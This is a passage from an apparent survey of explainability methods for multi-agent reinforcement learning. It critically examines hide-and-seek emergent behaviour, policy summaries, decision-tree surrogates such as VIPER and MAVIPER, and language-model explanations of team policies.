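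The experiment shows that the network's memory contains information about what will happen, but it doesn't show that the memory contains a plan. If three enemy heroes have just died and five healthy heroes stand near a tower, almost anyone can predict that the tower will fall. The decoders also predicted attacks by the other team, which can't have been this team's plans.

Researchers could train a decoder on the visible game situation alone to see whether the network's memory adds anything. They could also alter the part of the memory that seems to represent the target and check whether the heroes go somewhere else. Raiman and colleagues report neither test, so their evidence supports a forecast of the heroes' movements but doesn't show whether the forecast guides them.

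A forecast could still help an observer. At the April 2019 event, people played on teams with the trained agents, and the agents' predictions gave them some idea of where their teammates were going. Raiman and colleagues suggest this could support collaboration, but did not measure whether it improved anyone's play.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. At each step after that, the hiders received 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team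 that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents received no reward for using objects.

As each side adapted to the other, the researchers saw six stages.

| Stage | New behavior | Training games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls as a shelter | About 25 million |
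| Ramp use | Seekers climb ramps to get into the shelter | About 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter and jump in | About 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching games and tracking how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. When hiders began building forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation phase. When seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more during the rest of the game. Reward was a poor guide to the stages, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defense.

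The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, so box surfing surprised them. A seeker climbs a locked ramp at the edge of the area, steps onto a box, grabs it, and rides it toward the shelter. Understanding why this works requires knowing that the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. The counts showed only a slight increase in box movement. Someone who saw that increase without watching a game would hardly have guessed what the seekers were doing, and Baker and colleagues note that such totals don't even show which way an object moved.

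Baker and colleagues' evidence for teamwork is less convincing. During surf defense, teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The researchers take this as a sign that the hiders divided the labor, but two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. To show division of labor, the researchers would have needed to compare the teams with hiders that could not respond to each other.

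### Testing what the agents had learned

Phrases like "fort building" suggest a general skill that an agent could use elsewhere. Baker and colleagues tested this by training agents on five new single-agent tasks. They compared agents that had already trained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and agents that had earlier been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. Building a shelter around a cylinder was the task closest to their apparent specialty, but they learned it slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended up at the same level.

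Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, also did about as well on the building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the later agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. The tests don't show that the agents lacked these skills within hide-and-seek, but they do give reason not to use the phrase "can build shelters" to predict what the agents will do in a new setting.

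The researchers also tested their understanding of how the rules shape behavior by changing the game and retraining the agents. Without walls, the agents went through only four stages, or two when each team had a single agent. To see whether hiders would build forts around food, the researchers gave them extra rewards for eating it while hidden, and the hiders did build the forts. When the food kept reappearing in new places across a larger area, the hiders ignored it and built a small fort for themselves.

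In another version, the hiders only had to keep seekers away from food scattered across the center of the room. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build one large fort around as much of the food as possible.

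## Summaries of team behavior

Learning how a trained team behaves by watching it play is slow, and the games an observer sees may not be typical. A policy summary is a short account of what a team usually does, presented as selected clips, a chart or a diagram. A program produces it from recorded runs, using a preset rule for what to show.

### Selected clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed making a short video of a single agent from the moments when the most is at stake. They define the importance of a state s as

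I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions a that the agent could take. A car choosing between two streets that lead home equally fast is in an unimportant state. A car approaching its highway exit is in an important one, because missing the exit means a long detour.

In the experiments, the program ran an agent through 50 simulated games and computed the importance score I(s) at every step. It kept the five highest-scoring moments, replacing the lowest whenever a higher-scoring one occurred. Each moment became a clip of 40 consecutive states, including the ten after the important one, so that viewers could see how the situation arose and what followed. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, which makes the summary less likely to show five near-identical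 escapes.

Amir and Amir note that the formula is sensitive to the number of actions, because it includes actions the agent would never consider. Suppose turning left is worth 8 and turning right 7.9, so the importance is 0.1. If the car could also drive into a wall, worth −50, the importance would rise to 58, and it would be about as high at every other junction with a wall. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses a later version that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest, which brings the importance back to 0.1.

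### Stakes that no single robot can see

The formula has a different problem with teams. The two robots at the heavy object earn 1 if both push and 0 otherwise. When both are waiting, neither can earn anything by pushing alone, so the gap between best and worst action is 0 for each robot. A program that scored each robot separately would leave this moment out of the video, even though the robots are missing a reward they could earn by pushing together. The best joint action is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, so the joint gap is 1.

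If both robots push, each one's gap rises to 1, because either could make the attempt fail by waiting. Scoring the robots separately would therefore favor successful attempts over moments when both stand idle, and viewers would get too good an impression of the team.

These calculations hold the partner's action fixed, but a robot's own value estimate does not. If the partner pushed 30 percent of the time in training, the robot's estimated gap is about 0.3 at every attempt, whatever the partner is about to do.

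Scoring joint actions works for the heavy object, but it makes the formula more sensitive to bad options. The worst of the rescue team's 125 joint actions may be something no trained team would do. Subtracting the second-highest value instead fails for the two robots that must swerve the same way to avoid each other. Their two best joint actions are tied, so the gap is 0 and the program would skip a moment when the robots could crash.

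Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) argue in *SySLLM* that even well-chosen clips leave the viewer to work out the pattern, so they have a language model write the summary instead. Their program logs 50 episodes of one agent, translates every observation and action into words by fixed rules, and gives the log to GPT-4 Turbo. For an agent that learned to unlock a door, the summary included the finding that episodes took 15 to 25 steps on average and often earned close to the maximum reward. The average over 500 episodes was indeed 20.25 steps, but the finding omits that the agent failed in 7 percent of them. Admoni and colleagues also warn that language models can describe plausible behavior that never occurred, although their summaries largely agreed with those of six experts.

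### From recorded runs to a chart

Boggess and colleagues (2022) designed their summaries for teams from the start. They assume that the agents follow one joint policy, which takes every agent's state into account. Their program replaces each robot's detailed state with true-or-false features that the user has chosen, and combines these into one abstract state for the team. A rescue team of three robots with six features each could have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 abstract states, but the trained team reached only 63.

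The program then counts how often the team moves from one abstract state to another during test runs. If the team left a state 100 times and went to a particular next state 60 of those times, that transition has a probability of 0.6. The abstract states and the transitions between them form a policy abstraction, a small model of the team's behavior.

To find the most probable path through this model, the program gives each transition a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Probabilities multiply along a path, while their logarithms add up, so the shortest path is also the most probable one. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, does the search. The program then goes along the path, notes which robots completed which tasks, and draws a chart. For the three rescue robots, a path of eight states gives this:

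| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aerial robot** | Victim | | Fire |
| **Ground robot 1** | | Obstacle | |
| **Ground robot 2** | Victim | Obstacle | |

The chart shows cooperation directly, because robots with the same task in the same column did that task together. The charts also stay small. With 19 warehouse robots, the largest team Boggess and colleagues tried, the abstraction had 114 states and 1,500 transitions, while the chart had 19 rows and two columns. In their user study, participants answered more questions correctly with charts than with animations of the same path.

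A small example shows how the calculation works, and how it can go wrong. Suppose the rescue team behaves as follows in 100 runs.

| First two tasks | Robot that then fights the fire | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, then obstacle | Ground robot 1 | 30 |
| Victim, then obstacle | Ground robot 2 | 30 |
| Obstacle, then victim | Aerial robot | 40 |

Suppose also that the features record which tasks are complete, but not their order. From the start, the team goes to "victim rescued" with probability 0.6 (length 0.51, using natural logarithms) and to "obstacle removed" with probability 0.4 (length 0.92). Both states lead to "victim rescued and obstacle removed" with probability 1 (length 0). From there, the aerial robot fights the fire with probability 0.4 (length 0.92), and each ground robot does so with probability 0.3 (length 1.20).

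The shortest path begins with the victim and ends with the aerial robot at the fire. Its length is 0.51 + 0 + 0.92 = 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. No other path exceeds 0.18. But this sequence happened in none of the 100 runs. Every individual transition did happen, so the abstraction is "sound" as Boggess and colleagues define it, but the path joins the beginning of one kind of run to the end of another.

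A feature that records which task came first would prevent the error, and the program would correctly find the obstacle-first sequence, with a probability of 0.4. But users choose the features, and they may not know beforehand that the order matters.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) defines a transition's probability as the probability of the next state given the current state and the joint action. Used alone, this probability doesn't reflect how often the team chooses the action. If the team takes a joint action only once in 100 visits to a state, but always with the same result, the transition would have probability 1 and length 0. To find the team's most probable behavior, the program has to divide each transition's count by the count of all departures from the state, whatever the action, as in the example above.

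The most probable path also may not produce the most probable chart. The chart leaves out the steps between tasks, so many paths can produce the same chart. Suppose chart A comes from a single path with a probability of 0.2, and chart B comes from ten paths with a probability of 0.08 each. The program would draw chart A, although chart B describes 80 percent of the runs. Counting whole task sequences in the recorded runs would avoid both this problem and combining halves of different runs.

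### Diagrams for decentralized teams

Boggess and colleagues took roughly that approach in their 2026 paper on decentralized teams, whose members keep separate logs of the tasks they complete. They summarize each episode as a Hasse diagram, in which nodes stand for tasks and arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones where the order is known.

Suppose robot 1's log lists A and then C, and robot 2's log lists only B. The program starts with an empty node. It adds A, with an arrow from the start, then C, with an arrow from A, and labels both with robot 1. From the second log it adds B, with another arrow from the start:

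Start → A (robot 1) → C (robot 1)

Start → B (robot 2)

No arrow connects B to A or C, so B may have come first, last or in between. Suppose instead that the robots did C together, so robot 2's log lists B and then C. The program finds the existing node for C, adds robot 2 to its label and draws an arrow from B. C must then have come last, but A and B could have come in either order. The program can order different robots' tasks relative to each other only through the tasks they share. Finally, it deletes any arrow between two tasks if a longer route already connects them.

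Boggess and colleagues prove that each agent's whole log lies along some path in the diagram (completeness) and that every path keeps each agent's tasks in the same order as in its log (correctness). In the first diagram, the upper path contains all of robot 1's tasks and the lower path all of robot 2's. The proof works mainly because the program draws arrows only between consecutive entries in a log and deletes an arrow only when another route remains.

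The guarantee covers a single episode and assumes that agents finish a joint task at the same moment. It wouldn't hold if an agent repeated a task. If a robot logged A, B and then A again, the procedure would reuse the node for A and draw arrows both ways between A and B. Repeated tasks would need separate names, such as "first delivery" and "second delivery."

For a rescue mission with nine agents and seven tasks, each diagram had 8 nodes, one for each task plus the start, while the baseline display had 534. But the baseline showed every task sequence that each agent followed over 100 episodes, and a diagram covers only one episode, so the fairer comparison is with 100 diagrams, which have 800 nodes in total. The diagrams still have an advantage, because adding agents doesn't add nodes.

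The diagrams are less informative when robots seldom depend on each other. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the diagrams had 20 nodes and 19 arrows. Each task therefore had exactly one arrow leading to it, so the diagrams showed little more than separate lists of tasks.

The larger difficulty is that the 100 rescue episodes produced 100 different diagrams. To show what a team is likely to do, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many episodes and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here no diagram occurred more than once. They see it as a sign of regularity that the diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But an observer can learn little about what a team did from the number of arrows. "A before C, with B at any time" and "B before C, with A at any time" have the same number of arrows and would lead an observer to expect different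 things. Counting specific facts across all 100 episodes, such as how often the team rescued the victim before clearing the obstacle, would probably be more useful.

### Strategies from StarCraft battles

Charts and diagrams of completed tasks suit missions that divide neatly into tasks. Battles don't divide this way, so *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Khaing, Geng and colleagues, 2024) summarizes actions instead. In its harder StarCraft scenario, four siege tanks had to defeat enemy units and reach a target via eight points on the map.

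A memory network first stores the tanks' actions together with their times, and groups similar events and episodes. The program then divides an episode into intervals and averages the events within each one. It drops actions that too few tanks performed, and merges consecutive intervals that look the same. A winning battle of 254 steps became 60 intervals and, after merging, a table of 26 entries. This is the part where the fighting takes place:

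| Steps | Actions that at least two tanks performed |
|---|---|
| 53–56 | Move north |
| 57–60 | Attack enemy 1 |
| 61–68 | Attack enemy 2 |
| 69–72 | Attack enemy 0 |
| 73–76 | Attack enemy 3 |
| 77–84 | No action; move north |

The table makes it easy to see that at least two tanks fired at the same enemy each time, and that they attacked the enemies one after another. An observer would struggle to notice this in 254 lists of four actions. Someone who knows the game can also infer from the last entry that two of the four tanks had probably been destroyed by then, because the StarCraft benchmark reserves "no action" for destroyed units.

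The method drops whatever a tank does alone. If one tank draws the enemy's fire while the other three attack, the table will show only the attack. If all four tanks do different things, the table will show nothing. The filter therefore works well only for teams whose members act alike. The entries also don't identify the tanks, so a reader can't tell from "no action; move north" which ones survived.

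*MEASE* (Khaing, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the method by using its summaries as instructions for the agents. Teams that followed the summaries won 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the original policy. This is strong evidence that the summaries retain what the agents need to win, and few other summary methods are tested this strictly. It is weaker evidence that the summaries accurately describe the original team's behavior, because two teams can win equally often while behaving differently. A timetable of actions also omits what the agents were responding to, so an observer can't use it to predict what they would do if the enemy came from another direction.

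### Rare failures

A summary of the most common behavior leaves out the unusual runs in which something goes wrong, and an observer who has to decide when to step in may care most about those. The charts from 2022 can't show a failed mission, even if most missions fail, because the program looks for the most probable path from the start to a state in which all the tasks are complete.

One remedy is to show several plans, as Boggess and colleagues did in their 2026 user study. They displayed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes, with the percentage of episodes that followed each. Three plans would be enough to describe the whole joint policy of the two robots that divide tasks X and Y between them, but would cover only 3 percent of the nine rescue agents' 100 different diagrams. Even then, the percentages would show the observer how much is missing, which a single chart doesn't.

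Another remedy is to rank moments by what is at stake, as HIGHLIGHTS does. The video can then include a rare near-disaster, if one occurs in the simulations. A failure that happens in 1 percent of games has only about a 40 percent chance of occurring at least once in 50 games. The agent must also recognize the danger, because the ranking uses its own value estimates. If it wrongly expects the same reward from a safe action and a disastrous one, the gap between its estimates is 0, and the program will skip a mistake that a supervisor needs to know about. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognize important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. They also want summaries to show how likely each situation is, since viewers may otherwise give too much weight to a few dramatic clips.

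Amitai and Amir look for moments when two agents' policies choose different actions. They developed their method because separate HIGHLIGHTS videos can look similar when two agents consider the same moments most important and act alike in them, even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. One agent plays while the program checks at every step what the other would do. When their actions differ, the second agent plays on alone for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up. The second agent then returns to the point of disagreement and continues to follow the first. Afterwards the agents swap roles.

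The program ranks disagreements by importance, which is the difference in value between the two final states they lead to. It scales each agent's value estimates to between 0 and 1 and adds the two agents' estimates for each final state. If both agents rate the first state 0.9 and the second 0.2, the importance is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Choices that make no difference, such as overtaking a car on the left or on the right, score close to 0.

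An observer could use this method to compare a new policy with an older, trusted one. The comparison could reveal a fault that neither policy's usual behavior would show, but not one that both policies share. The ranking can also underrate a serious disagreement. If each agent rates its own outcome 0.9 and the other's 0.2, each outcome's ratings add up to 1.1, so the disagreement's importance is 0. The program would rank it last, although at least one of the agents must be badly wrong.

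Amitai and Amir developed the method for single agents. Applying it to teams would require deciding whether to compare whole teams or to swap individual robots between them. Suppose the robots in one team always swerve left to pass each other, and those in another always swerve right. Comparing whole teams would show a harmless difference, since both pass safely, but putting one robot from the second team into the first would cause a crash. A manager who plans to replace robots one at a time would need the comparison that swaps individual robots.

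Collecting more runs also helps, especially from situations the team seldom reaches. Boggess and colleagues (2023) concede that an abstraction built from sampled runs may not capture everything a team can do. Their program can start extra runs from the states closest to a sequence the user has asked about, prioritizing those with the fewest samples. This can uncover rare behavior, but only if the user asks about it.

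A simpler approach would be to sort the recorded runs by outcome and summarize the failures separately. The memory network in Khaing and colleagues' newer system already stores whether the team won or lost each battle, so the same steps could produce a table for defeats. For the rescue robots, a chart of only the unfinished missions would show which tasks the team usually completed before it got stuck. Someone would still have to define failure, because if the robots complete every task but reach the victim last, the program will count the mission as a success unless the definition includes a time limit for the rescue.

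## Turning learned team policies into decision trees and programs

A decision tree shows what a team would do in situations that never came up in past runs, which a summary of those runs can't show. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, such as "Is the victim within two squares? If so, go to the victim." Researchers use these trees as surrogate policies, which are readable models that imitate a neural network's choices. For teams, they usually build one tree per agent.

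In simple cases, reading the trees side by side shows how the agents coordinate. Suppose the two robots that divide tasks X and Y both respond to where a mission starts:

| Start | Robot 1's tree | Robot 2's tree |
|---|---|---|
| West | X | Y |
| Center | X | X |
| East | Y | X |

An observer can see which cue the robots share and that they never both take Y. The percentages for each robot did not show either fact. However, trees for real teams contain far more tests and match the networks only approximately.

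### Copying one network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, the method behind most of this work, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted to prove that policies were safe, which is much easier with a tree than with a neural network.

VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's choices. If the tree is fitted only to recordings of the network in action, its mistakes can lead to situations that the network never got into, for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches, adds this to the data and fits a new tree. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the tree that performs best.

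A small tree can't copy everything, so VIPER concentrates on states where a wrong action is costly. It samples each recorded state s with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V\*(s) − min Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the reward the network can expect if it continues as usual, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. If the network always takes the action it rates highest, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose video clips, and absurd options distort it just as easily.

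With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes (tests plus leaves, which give the final actions) achieved a perfect score at Pong. Imitation without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage in their own Pong experiments. They suggest the difference may come from inaccurate value estimates, or from their trees, which can test the difference between two features and are limited in number of leaves instead of depth. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A large tree therefore doesn't prove that the network's policy is complicated.

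### From one tree to a team of trees

The simplest extension to teams, which Milani and colleagues call IVIPER, runs VIPER separately for each agent. While the program trains one agent's tree, all the other agents keep using their neural networks. The weight of a state for agent i is

wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ\*(x) − min Qᵢ\*(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ\*),

where x contains all the agents' observations, the minimum is over agent i's own actions aᵢ, and a₋ᵢ\* is what the other agents' networks would do.

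This can go wrong when teammates back each other up. Suppose the team earns 1 if at least one of two robots goes to a fire, and both networks would go. Since the second robot goes, the first robot's choice makes no difference, so the state's weight for the first robot is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true for the second. Neither tree trains on this state, so they may both learn to stay away. If they do, each tree would do well when tested with a neural partner, but in a team of two trees, neither robot would go to the fire.

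Milani and colleagues' other method, MAVIPER, averages the weight over all the actions the teammates might take. If the other robot is equally likely to go or stay, the weight at the fire is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so both trees train on that situation. MAVIPER also collects its data from runs in which all the agents follow their latest trees.

The program then grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a test to one agent's tree, it predicts which action each agent's finished tree will choose in every recorded state. It drops the states where too few agents would choose correctly, because one agent's correct action is often useless if its teammates choose the wrong ones.

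Suppose two trees each copy their networks correctly in 80 of 100 states. The pair acts correctly in 80 states if both trees make their mistakes in the same 20, but in only 60 if their mistakes never overlap. Dropping states that a teammate will get wrong from a tree's training data makes the trees more likely to make their mistakes in the same states.

Milani and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated tasks, using trees at most six tests deep. In physical deception, two defenders cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which one is real. In cooperative navigation, three agents cover three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two predators chase two faster prey.

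The first test replaced one agent's network with that agent's tree and measured the team's performance as a fraction of what it had achieved with networks alone. With trees of depth six, this fraction was above 0.75 in every task for MAVIPER, and for IVIPER in every case except the adversary in physical deception. Since all the tree's teammates were still networks, these results are weak evidence that trees can coordinate with each other.

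Replacing whole teams is a better test. MAVIPER's teams did better than IVIPER's in physical deception and at every tree depth in cooperative navigation, but were clearly ahead in only two predator-prey settings. With trees of depth four, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets in about 77 percent of episodes against a variety of opponents, compared with 33 percent for IVIPER's.

With MAVIPER, the first defender's tree most often used the position of the second target, and the second defender's tree most often used the position of the first. With IVIPER, both trees relied mainly on the real target, which made it harder to cover both targets and easier for the adversary to guess which was real. Comparing the two MAVIPER trees reveals a division of labor that neither tree shows alone, although the neural defenders may split the targets differently.

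### Faster training, and traffic lights

Growing trees together is slow. HYDRAVIPER, which Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) present in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, builds coordination into the choice of training data instead. It averages the value estimates of the team's members and gives each set of observations o the weight

w(o) = Q̄\*(o, a\*) − min Q̄\*(o, a),

where a\* is the joint action that the networks would choose and the minimum is over all the team's joint actions. At the fire, the worst joint action is for both robots to stay away, so the weight is 1 − 0 = 1. All the team's trees learn from the same weighted sample, but the program fits each one separately.

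HYDRAVIPER also needs less simulation. Early trees perform poorly and reach situations that the finished trees will seldom meet. After the first round, HYDRAVIPER therefore runs only enough new episodes to replace states with negligible weight, and saves the rest of its simulation budget for later rounds. To choose the final team, it gives every candidate a few trial runs, then uses most of the remaining runs on the promising ones.

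Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights from the German cities of Cologne (three intersections) and Ingolstadt (seven). Each intersection had its own agent, and the trees had a maximum depth of four.

| | Cologne: average queue | Cologne: training time | Ingolstadt: average queue | Ingolstadt: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural networks** | 18.9 | – | 23.0 | – |
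| **IVIPER** | 22.1 | 9.4 hours | 21.5 | 21.0 hours |
| **MAVIPER** | 25.9 | 10.4 hours | 24.3 | 14.5 hours |
| **HYDRAVIPER** | 16.7 | 3.8 hours | 19.8 | 3.1 hours |
| **HYDRAVIPER with a tenth of the simulated runs** | 18.8 | 0.5 hours | 21.9 | 1.8 hours |

MAVIPER had the longest queues in both cities, so growing trees together doesn't guarantee good coordination. In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER and MAVIPER performed equally well, though neither matched the neural networks. HYDRAVIPER took about three and a half minutes, while MAVIPER took almost six hours.

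Searching for the worst joint action takes more computation as teams grow. Dividing Ingolstadt's traffic lights into two groups of neighbors cut the number of joint actions to check from 1,944 to 72 for the larger group, and reduced the runtime by 20 percent with no loss of performance.

### Does a tree that scores well choose as the network does?

HYDRAVIPER's trees produced queues in Ingolstadt that were 14 percent shorter than those of the networks they imitated, a difference larger than the margin of error. Trees that made the same choices as the networks would have produced the same queues, so the shorter queues are evidence that the trees are not faithful copies. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree performs poorly when it approximates its expert poorly, but this example shows that a tree can also differ from its expert and perform better.

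If the trees replace the networks, as Milani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues intend, each tree is its agent's policy, so anyone who follows its tests will arrive at the action the agent takes. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, researchers need to measure how often the two choose the same action in the situations the network encounters. For a team, they also need to measure how often all the trees match their networks at the same time. If seven trees each match their networks 95 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, all seven will match only about 70 percent of the time.

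The best tree to deploy can be a poor explanation of the expert policy it imitates. Bastani and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a row of positions. The expert policy goes left almost to the end, then steps down to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left copies every choice except the last and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right copies almost none of the expert's choices but earns a slightly smaller reward than the expert at the other end. They judge policies by the reward lost, so they prefer "always right," even though "always left" predicts the expert's choices much better.

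A surrogate can also have faults that the network doesn't. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that got a perfect score in test games. A program that checks logical formulas found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly. Because the tree was small, Bastani and colleagues could repair it by adding one test to it and prove that the new version never loses. Anyone who had used the unrepaired tree to explain the network would have wrongly warned people that the network had this fault.

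A tree can agree perfectly with the original policy and still respond to different things. Kohler and colleagues copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies set amounts of fertilizer 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Their extracted program chose the same amounts every time, but none of its tests uses the date alone. They compare nitrogen with the number of days, grain weight, growth stage or total plant mass. An agricultural expert found these features sensible, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the original rule depended on grain weight. If the maize grew unusually slowly, the program and the rule might disagree.

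This problem is likely to be worse in teams, because coordinated agents' movements are correlated. If the second ground robot heads for the victim whenever the aerial robot does, a tree could predict the ground robot's behavior equally well from the victim's position or the aerial robot's. To find out which position the network responds to, researchers would have to move only the aerial robot and check whether the network's action changes.

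### How much of a tree people can read

A decision tree of depth six can have up to 63 tests and 64 leaves. Finding the action for one situation takes at most six comparisons, which most people could manage, but remembering the whole policy is much harder. Kohler and colleagues similarly accept that people can always trace the rules behind a single decision in one of VIPER's trees, but argue that deep trees are not interpretable because people can't carry out the computation themselves. VIPER's tree for controlling a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

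Several small trees can also be hard to read together. Seven trees of depth four, as in Ingolstadt, have up to 105 tests, and working out a single joint action takes up to 28 comparisons. To check that the team never does something, such as sending two streams of traffic toward the same blocked road, a reader would have to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. There are up to 16⁷, or about 268 million, though many of them can't occur together. In tasks with moving agents, each tree also measures positions relative to its own agent, so the same target has different coordinates in different trees.

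Milani and colleagues assume that small trees are interpretable, and Chen and colleagues judge theirs by performance and runtime. Neither group measured how well people can use several trees to predict joint behavior.

### Programs and concepts inside the policy

Kohler and colleagues turn their trees into short Python programs, which people can edit as well as read. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent picked up divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game didn't reward it for that. The researchers added one line that made the submarine go up when it was carrying a diver, and the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The edit had the result they expected, which is good evidence that they understood that part of the program.

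A program can also control only one part of a team's behavior. Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, use one to decide which teammates each agent listens to, while a neural network still chooses the movements. In one task, groups of agents cross paths on the way to their goals. The program for each agent has two rules:

- From the agents within a certain range of angles, choose the nearest.
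- From the agents at least 3.41 units away, choose one at random.

The first rule helps an agent avoid its neighbors, and the second lets it coordinate with the group coming the other way. The random choice stops the agents from all contacting the same one.

To find such a program, Inala and colleagues first trained a network in which every agent received messages from all the others and gave each message a different weight. They then searched for short rules that led to similar movements with fewer messages, and retrained the network to work with those rules. The retrained teams performed about as well as the original in two navigation tasks and slightly worse in a third. The program describes exactly which agents receive messages from which others in the retrained team, but it doesn't describe the original team or explain what the agents do with the messages.

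Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build readable information into the network itself. An expert in the task chooses a set of concepts, and the network must estimate these before it can choose an action. For the rescue robots, one concept might be "another robot is already going to the victim." *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the training objective as

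L = L_RL + λ · Σ Lᵢ,

where L_RL is the usual loss for earning too little reward, Lᵢ is the error in estimating concept i, and λ sets how much these errors matter.

During a mission, an observer could see and correct a robot's mistaken estimate that a teammate is on its way. Zabounidis and colleagues report that such corrections improved performance. The policy itself uses the displayed concepts, so there is no surrogate. But a neural network still maps those concepts to actions, so the observer can see what the robot estimates about the situation without knowing why that leads to a particular action, such as turning left.

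### Logical rules and verbal accounts

Logical rules can describe a network without replacing it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* starts from recorded behavior and a list of human-defined features. A program then searches for a short set of rules that fits the examples. For two robots that deliver requested shelves in a warehouse, one rule was to move forward when the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

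The rules are easy to read, but they matched the robots' behavior poorly. They recommended the action a robot took about 8 percent of the time early in training and almost 30 percent by the end. Even this measure is generous, since it doesn't penalize rules that recommend several actions.

The rules for loading shelves did better than those for moving. The researchers suggest that movements are harder to capture because robots can combine them in different ways, such as turning left three times to turn right. The features also don't include which way a robot is facing, which is another likely reason. Moving forward brings a robot closer to a shelf to its north only if it is facing north.

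In a task similar to physical deception, the two defenders' rules disagreed with each other almost as much as with the adversary's. The researchers think the defenders had probably specialized, for example by covering different targets. Comparing rules extracted from two sets of runs by the same defender would show how much of the disagreement comes from the extraction method.

Language models can turn decision trees into ordinary sentences. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that needs only recorded states and actions. It fits a tree to an agent's behavior once. Whenever someone asks about an action, it extracts the path of tests that the tree applied in that situation and gives it to a language model to explain. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) reports that giving the model this path produces fewer made-up details than other ways of describing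 the agent's behavior. A path is also short enough to fit in the model's input, even if the whole tree is large.

Such an explanation can be wrong if the tree misrepresents the agent or the language model misrepresents the tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a search-and-rescue example in which a path through the tree shows that a robot removes rubble as soon as it finds any. The researchers interpret this as giving priority to rescue, though they acknowledge that the tree doesn't model causes and that its rules only approximate the agent's reasons. An observer can check against recorded runs whether the robot removes rubble when it finds some. The claim that it wants to rescue people goes further, because a robot that had learned to clear rubble for its own sake could produce the same path.

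Kohler and colleagues raise a related concern, that a language model may base its explanation of a policy on prior information about the game. The explanation could then sound right even if the policy were wrong. One could test this by giving the model the path of a robot designed to avoid victims and seeing whether it still describes a rescue.

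## Answering questions about what a team did and did not do

Someone watching the rescue robots may have a specific question, such as when the aerial robot rescues the victim or why two ground robots are ignoring an obstacle. Reading every robot's decision tree is a slow way to find out. Several programs answer such questions directly by comparing recorded or simulated situations in which the team did something with those in which it did not.

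In 2022, Boggess and colleagues adapted a question-answering method that Hayes and Shah had designed for single robots so that it works for teams. The adapted method answers three kinds of question: when certain agents do something, why they don't do it in a particular situation, and what they do under given conditions. It uses the policy abstraction, the small model of the team whose states are lists of true-or-false facts about each robot.

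### Finding the shortest condition

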